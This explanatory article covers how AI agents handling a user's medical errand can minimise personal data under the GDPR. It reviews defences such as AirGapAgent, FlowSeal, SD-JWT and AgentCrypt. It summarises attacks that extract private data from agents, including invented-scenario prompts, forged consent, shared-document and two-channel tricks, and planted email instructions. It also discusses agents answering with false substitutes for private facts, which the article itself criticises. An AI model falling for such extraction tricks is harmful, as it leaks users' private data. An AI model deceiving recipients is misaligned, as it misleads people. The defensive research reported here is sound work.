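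Article 5 of the GDPR contains two principles that limit the use of personal data. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect personal data for a specific purpose and not reuse it for an incompatible one. Data minimisation requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for that purpose. UK law uses the same words. The data must be adequate as well as limited because a cardiologist who receives too little can't treat Maria properly.

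The ICO tells organisations not to give an agent access to information just in case it becomes useful later. The AEPD applies the same principle to each step of a task. When an agent answers emails, the step that checks the grammar doesn't need the recipient's name, and the step that sends the message doesn't need to analyse its content. The AEPD's guide also describes an employer who wants to know whether an employee is on an event's guest list. An agent could download the list and see who else is coming, or it could just ask the organiser whether the employee is on it. A human assistant would have the same choice, so the amount of data collected depends on how the employer designs the task.

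Both regulators still hold the organisation responsible when an agent picks its own sources and steps, even though the agent then seems to take over part of the controller's role. The ICO reasons that the organisation decides whether to deploy the agent and how much risk to accept. University of Exeter's *Agentic AI tests the limits of data protection law, study finds* reports that the law professor Ana Beduschi reaches the same conclusion. She considers agents sophisticated tools, even though they may shape how the processing happens. Holding the agent responsible instead would leave people worse off, because they can't claim compensation from software.

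The GDPR doesn't cover what Maria does for purely personal purposes, so she doesn't breach it if her agent shares too much data. The clinic is the controller of the data its booking agent requests, and a company that runs that agent for the clinic is normally its processor. The company behind Maria's assistant is probably a controller itself, at least for any data it uses for its own purposes, such as training models.

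### Tasks without a fixed list of necessary data

In *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, Webber recommends assessing every field an agent could read before deploying it. A purchasing agent, for example, may need a supplier's risk score but not the files on its lawsuits. This works for an agent with one job, but Maria's assistant may book a doctor's appointment today and a holiday tomorrow. Even within one errand, it can't know whether the clinic wants an ECG until it has read the referral letter.

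The people the ICO consulted disagreed about how much access agents should have. Some wanted users to choose an agent's access in advance, or to extend it gradually as the agent proves reliable. Others preferred broad access from the start, because an agent performs better with more context. The ICO expects data minimisation to be harder for open-ended agents, and says it is unclear which technical measures will reconcile minimisation with performance.

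One experiment suggests that filtering the personal data an agent receives can work less well when the task is vague. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to select which facts about a user an agent may have. The system withheld 96.8% of the facts the task didn't call for when the filter knew the exact task, but 68.6% when it knew only the general area, such as "recommend". The share fell from 95.7% to 50.0% for choosing a film and stayed at 100% for a doctor's appointment.

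An open-ended assistant can still do tasks with a specific purpose, such as "book a cardiology appointment", even though nobody can list the steps beforehand. A developer can set permissions for each task rather than for the whole assistant, then decide at each step whether the purpose justifies more access. If Maria says only "sort out my health paperwork", the agent should ask what she wants before it opens anything.

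### Fetching less

In this design, the agent starts each errand with no access to Maria's accounts and receives access only as a step requires it:

1. To find the referral, it may search only for messages from her doctor's practice.
2. To find a free time, it receives the hours when she is busy, without the titles of her calendar entries.
3. Once she has confirmed the clinic, it may fetch one ECG.
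4. Each permission ends when its step is finished.

Services must support these narrow requests. The calendar provider must be able to leave out the titles, for example, but many record services can't yet grant access to a single ECG. Ordinary program code should also remove the broader tools from the agent's list, because models in the PrivacyPeek test often fetched a full record when they could have requested only the necessary values.

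Maria has to trust the services to enforce the limits and the assistant's software to translate her request into suitable permissions. If those permissions are too narrow, the agent must interrupt her. The design also doesn't protect the ECG from planted instructions while the agent has access to it.

### Filtering data before the model sees it

An agent may need a whole document to find one fact. AirGapAgent therefore separates the model that reads the user's data from the one that talks to outsiders:

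1. The user states the task before the agent contacts anyone.
2. The filter model sees the task and all the user's data, and picks the facts that the task needs.
3. A second model talks to the outsider with only those facts in its input.
4. If the outsider asks for anything else, the system can ask the user.

The outsider's messages never reach the filter. An outsider who completely deceives the second model can get the selected facts but nothing more.

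Bagdasarian and colleagues invented 20 people with 26 personal facts each and had outsiders ask for these facts during eight tasks, such as booking a restaurant table. Some questions were plain, while others added a made-up situation, such as an alien invasion, that seemed to justify the request. The table gives results for an easier set of 20 facts and six tasks.

| Model and design | Gave needed facts, plain question | Withheld private facts, plain question | Withheld private facts, invented situation |
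|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra alone | 98.9% | 94.4% | 45.2% |
| Gemini Ultra with filter | 88.7% | 97.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4 alone | 79.6% | 93.8% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4 with filter | 78.9% | 97.0% | 86.8% |

With Gemini Ultra, the filter reduced usefulness by about ten percentage points because it sometimes removed facts needed for the task. Gemini Ultra also had an advantage in this test because it had produced the labels for which facts were private.

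The filtered version scored 84% against invented situations when the agents answered in their own words on the full set of facts and tasks. This probably understates the protection, because the scoring counted any answer except a refusal as a failure. For example, the system scored only 30% on whether the user had a pet, even though the filter never passed that fact on.

These models are now old, and newer ones might resist the invented stories better. The separation is still useful because it doesn't depend on the second model's resistance. But Bagdasarian and colleagues assumed that the user's data was trustworthy and came as a neat list of facts. Maria's mailbox is free text that strangers can add to, so a planted email would reach the filter model itself. CaMeL addresses this problem by giving the model that reads mail no tools.

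*Minim* (2026) applies a similar idea to web pages. A trusted filter on the user's side keeps about 12% of a page's elements, such as buttons, input boxes and relevant text, and removes the rest before the agent reads the page. Much of what it removes is layout, so the figure doesn't measure how much personal data is removed.

### Placeholders for real values

Some data only has to pass through the agent unchanged. Before the model reads the letter, a program can replace Maria's name with "PERSON_1" and her insurance number with "NUMBER_1", and keep the real values in a private list. The model then writes a booking request with the placeholders. Before the request goes out, the program checks the recipient and puts the real values back.

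The AEPD recommends that organisations use one-time tokens in place of their staff's identities when an agent contacts outside services. This makes it harder for those services to build a profile of a staff member, and for the agent to accept a contract in that person's name by mistake.

Placeholders work well for names and account numbers, which the model only needs to copy, but badly for anything it has to reason about. If the program hides the dates in Maria's calendar, the model can't find a free afternoon. Lahjouji and Colaco describe this as the common limit of such methods, because a change strong enough to protect the data may also break the task.

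Maria must trust the program that holds the list, and the program must recognise personal data before it can replace it. It may replace her name but leave a sentence about her son's therapy that identifies the family to anyone who knows them. A planted instruction can also make the agent address a message containing placeholders to a stranger. If the program restores the values without checking the recipient, the stranger receives the real data.

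### Rewriting what the agent sends

A developer can also change a message just before the agent sends it. *ToolMinimize* (2026) rewrites individual values in an agent's requests instead of allowing or blocking the whole request. For example, a weather service can give a forecast for New York without learning that the user is going to a particular cancer hospital there.

In a conversation, an agent can protect a private fact by leaving it out, describing it more generally or replacing it with something false. *Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods in 792 invented situations with seven models. In each situation, a recipient sent a message, the agent replied for the user, and the recipient asked two ordinary follow-up questions. Another model then read the conversation and guessed the private facts. An exact guess scored 1 and a guess of the right category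 scored 0.5.

The first two columns of figures show averages of the published results for the seven models. The last column shows how much more often the guesser found the exact fact after the follow-up questions.

| What the agent does | Leakage (0 to 1) | Usefulness (0 to 1) | Rise after follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.29 | 0.95 | 6.2 points |
| Leaves the fact out | 0.16 | 0.82 | 8.3 points |
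| Describes it generally | 0.24 | 0.81 | 11.8 points |
| Says something false | 0.22 | 0.94 | 3.9 points |

Omission leaked the least with every model, even after the follow-up questions. Xiao and colleagues still conclude that false substitutes offer the best balance, since they preserved 98.5% of the usefulness. Substitutes had the best combined score because recipients found them more satisfying, but that score doesn't include the harm of deceiving someone. An agent that invents a harmless reason for Maria's absence may get her into trouble with her employer later, and one that invents a medical fact could endanger her treatment. If the clinic asks why Tuesday doesn't suit her, the agent can offer Wednesday without giving a reason.

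The scoring also penalises general descriptions. "I have a medical appointment" is meant to reveal the category, but the guesser still earns half a point for repeating it.

### Instructions to the model and checks outside it

A developer could instead tell the agent to share data only with people who have permission. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, compared five defences that rely on a language model following such instructions with their own system, FlowSeal. It works as follows:

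1. Each sensitive record carries a label showing whose it is, based on where it came from.
2. Ordinary code intercepts every attempt by the agent to write or share something.
3. If the recipient has no permission for the records involved, a separate model compares the outgoing text with them. It doesn't see the conversation, so the outsider can't argue with it.
4. The code blocks any text that reveals a protected record. The agent can then ask the record's owner for consent.

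In the tests, an outsider without permission tried to get such records from an agent. Besides forging the owner's consent, the outsider used three newer tricks: inviting the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, asking it to tidy a list of true and false records, or making the request through one channel and collecting the data through another. The tidied list shows which records are true even if the agent writes nothing private, because the agent refuses to delete the real ones.

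The table gives the share of protected items that leaked and the share of harmless tasks the agent completed. Each figure comes from 105 situations, which the researchers ran three times.

| Defence | Forged consent | Shared document | Mixed list | Two channels | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to verify consent | 3.4% | 31.8% | 54.7% | 13.3% | 75.9% |
| A strict consent procedure | 1.9% | 52.2% | 75.6% | 43.8% | 44.7% |
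| The same procedure, refined | 1.2% | 51.8% | 69.7% | 39.7% | 60.7% |
| Instructions to consider privacy norms | 14.3% | 89.9% | 67.7% | 43.8% | 56.8% |
| A language model that filters outgoing messages | 19.2% | 62.2% | 54.2% | 63.9% | 25.1% |
| FlowSeal | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 72.4% |

The stricter consent procedures stopped more forgeries, but agents using them leaked more data under the new tricks. This is because the procedures start only when the agent recognises a request for information, and an invitation to edit a document doesn't look like one. *PrivacyFlow* likewise notes that instructions and checks on single transfers only partly prevent data from reaching the wrong recipient.

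FlowSeal's usefulness score of 72.4% comes from harmless tasks that didn't require the agent to share any sensitive data. In a further test, the owner was willing to consent, so sharing was the correct result. With FlowSeal, the agent shared only 32.7% of the records, compared with 61% to 86% under four of the other defences. It also asked for consent less often. Maria's errand consists largely of sending sensitive data with her approval, so FlowSeal would be less useful to her than its score suggests.

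Shim and colleagues designed both the new tricks and the system that defeats them, so other attackers may find gaps. They also excluded attacks that use planted instructions or dishonest tools. They compared only defences against an outsider who talks to the agent, and left out AirGapAgent, selective disclosure and encryption.

### Proving that Maria is insured

The clinic wants to know whether Maria has health insurance. Her agent could send a scan of her insurance certificate, but that would also show her address. With selective disclosure, she can prove chosen facts from a signed credential without showing the rest.

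Fett, Yasuda and Campbell (2025), in *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, define a standard way to do this, called SD-JWT. A JSON Web Token is a signed list of facts in a common format. In an SD-JWT, the issuer can replace facts in the list with hashes. Maria's credential might cover five facts:

| Fact | Random salt | What the signed credential contains | Shown to the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
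| Insured: yes | s₁ | h₁ | Yes |
| Name | s₂ | h₂ | Yes |
| Date of birth | s₃ | h₃ | Yes |
| Address | s₄ | h₄ | No |
| Insurance number | s₅ | h₅ | No |

A salt is a random string that the insurer generates separately for each fact. It then computes each hash from the salt, the label and the value:

h₁ = SHA-256(s₁, "insured", "yes")

The proof runs like this:

1. The insurer puts the five hashes and the public key of Maria's wallet app into the credential and signs it. It sends the wallet the credential and, separately, the five facts with their salts.
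2. The clinic asks for proof of insurance and supplies a one-time value.
3. The wallet sends the credential and the first three facts with their salts. It adds a short statement, signed with Maria's private key, that names the clinic and repeats the one-time value.
4. The clinic checks the insurer's signature. It recomputes h₁, h₂ and h₃ and confirms that all three are in the credential.
5. It checks Maria's signature against the public key in the credential, so that a thief can't reuse a copy.

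If the agent changed "no" to "yes", the new hash would not match any in the credential. The clinic also receives h₄ and h₅ but can't recover the address or the insurance number from them.

The salts prevent guessing. Without them, the clinic could hash every address in Maria's town and look for h₄. With a salt of 128 random bits, it would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ salts for each address, which no computer can do.

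The wallet should hold the facts and salts, not the agent. If the agent has all five facts and their salts, it can reveal them all, and the format can't prevent that. The clinic has to trust the insurer to state the facts correctly, and Maria has to trust her wallet to release only what she approved.

The method works only for facts that the issuer has separated in advance. A clinic that needs to know whether Maria is over 18 must see her date of birth unless the insurer included "over 18" as its own entry. An ECG or a doctor's letter can only be shared whole. Two companies that compare records can also recognise the same signature and hashes, so an issuer that wants to prevent this has to supply many single-use copies. The method does not stop a clinic from demanding all five facts when it needs fewer, or the agent from typing Maria's address into the notes box.

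### Encrypting the answer whatever the agent does

Selective disclosure limits what Maria shows, but an agent at the record service could still pick the wrong patient's file. In *AgentCrypt*, Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues (2025) try to make such mistakes harmless, since they accept that agents will make them.

In the paper's system, every item in a database has a rule for who may read it. The agent chooses which item to fetch, but a fixed program fetches it and encrypts it for the people the rule allows. The agent passes on the encrypted item but can't read it. In the paper's example, a personnel agent tells an assistant agent to send the salary of an employee, Aron, to his manager, Alice. The personnel agent confuses Aron with Aaron, so the assistant fetches Aaron's salary. The agents have failed at their task, but Aaron's salary stays private because the program encrypted it for his own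 manager and Alice can't open it.

Calculations need a stricter rule. Suppose Alice may see her own salary and Bob's, but not Charlie's. She asks for her own if Charlie earns more than 100,000, and for Bob's otherwise. Either number is one she may see, but learning which one she got would tell her about Charlie. The program therefore encrypts a result so that only someone with access to every input can read it:

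readers of the result = readers of input 1 ∩ readers of input 2 ∩ readers of input 3

Alice can't open the answer because she isn't among Charlie's permitted readers. For statistics such as a department-wide average, the organisation can approve specific calculations with looser rules. The agent that runs these calculations usually sees the raw data. To prevent this, the system can use fully homomorphic encryption, a slower method that computes on data without decrypting it.

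Karthikeyan and colleagues first tested ordinary mistakes in 144 scenarios. The agents chose the right database in 94.5% of them and the right calculation in 96.0%. Adding attacks and longer chains of agents brought the total to 914, which appears to count the 144 scenarios four times, once for each type of error. The agents were correct in 84% of the 914. By the published rates, they were correct in about 63% of the 338 harder cases and in none of the 12 based on real data thefts. The system preserved privacy in every case.

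The 100% figure follows from the design, because the program encrypts every result whatever the agent decides. A worse agent would produce more useless answers but no more readable ones. The test couldn't show what happens when someone writes the wrong rule for an item, because the researchers had prepared the rules themselves.

An organisation that uses AgentCrypt must trust the encrypting program, the people who label the data and the key server, which can generate anyone's key. Labelling is a lot of work, and an item without a label stops the process. The method suits a hospital's database better than Maria's mailbox. It also can't control what an authorised reader does with the data. Once the clinic has opened her ECG, it can copy or sell the file.

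### Keeping less in memory

After the errand, Maria's diagnosis may remain in the agent's memory, where a later question or planted instruction could bring it out. The AEPD suggests several limits for organisations:

- separate memories for different purposes, users and cases, so that a holiday booking can't draw on a medical one;
- fixed deletion dates for each type of data;
- no lasting memory at all for high-risk steps;
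- regular cleaning to remove outdated entries and stored passwords.

Unlike switching memory off, telling the model to ignore its memory leaves the data in place. Webber suggests deleting data as soon as the agent has finished with it, or setting a short retention period, such as 30 days, if the organisation must keep it longer.

Forgetting makes an assistant less convenient. Maria would have to tell it again that she prefers afternoon appointments, although a developer could keep that preference and delete the diagnosis. She must also trust the company to delete what it says it deletes. Lahjouji and Colaco found that none of the protections they surveyed removes data an agent has already written to its memory or search index. Beduschi adds that erasure becomes harder once data has influenced an agent's later decisions.

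Deletion also can't prevent a theft during the errand, and it doesn't remove copies that others hold. The clinic, for example, may have to keep Maria's ECG for years.

### Keeping less when an auditor needs more

The AEPD wants organisations to record which data an agent used, where it came from, which outside services received it and why. If Maria's ECG turns up at an insurance broker, these records can help trace how it got there. They also help people exercise their rights and help the organisation prove that it followed the law. Records can't stop a leak, as Lahjouji and Colaco point out, but a leak may go unnoticed without them.

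The same records can become the largest collection of personal data in the system. A language model that serves several departments may log the full text of every request, including facts about people who have nothing to do with the task. The AEPD warns that this logging can become surveillance of staff, and that someone may reuse the logs for other purposes, such as adjusting the model.

Its guide proposes dividing the records so that the shared model logs only the source and type of each request. Each department would keep the content it needs in its own log, under its own access and deletion rules. For Maria's errand, a short entry could read "14:05, ECG of 3 March, sent to the cardiology clinic, approved by the user". This would show who received the file without storing a second copy.

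It wouldn't show that the agent also mentioned her antidepressant in the notes box, and agents over-disclose most in free text. The developer could add a salted hash of the whole message. If the clinic later produced its copy, Maria could check whether it matched the hash. But if the clinic had deleted its copy or refused to share it, she couldn't use the hash to find out what her agent had written.

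Keeping an encrypted copy of the message on Maria's own device would solve this and leave the company with less data to lose. It is harder to decide how long to keep the copy. Services Australia learned of the Medicare intrusion almost three months after it happened, and by then a log that deleted entries after 30 days would have had no record of it.
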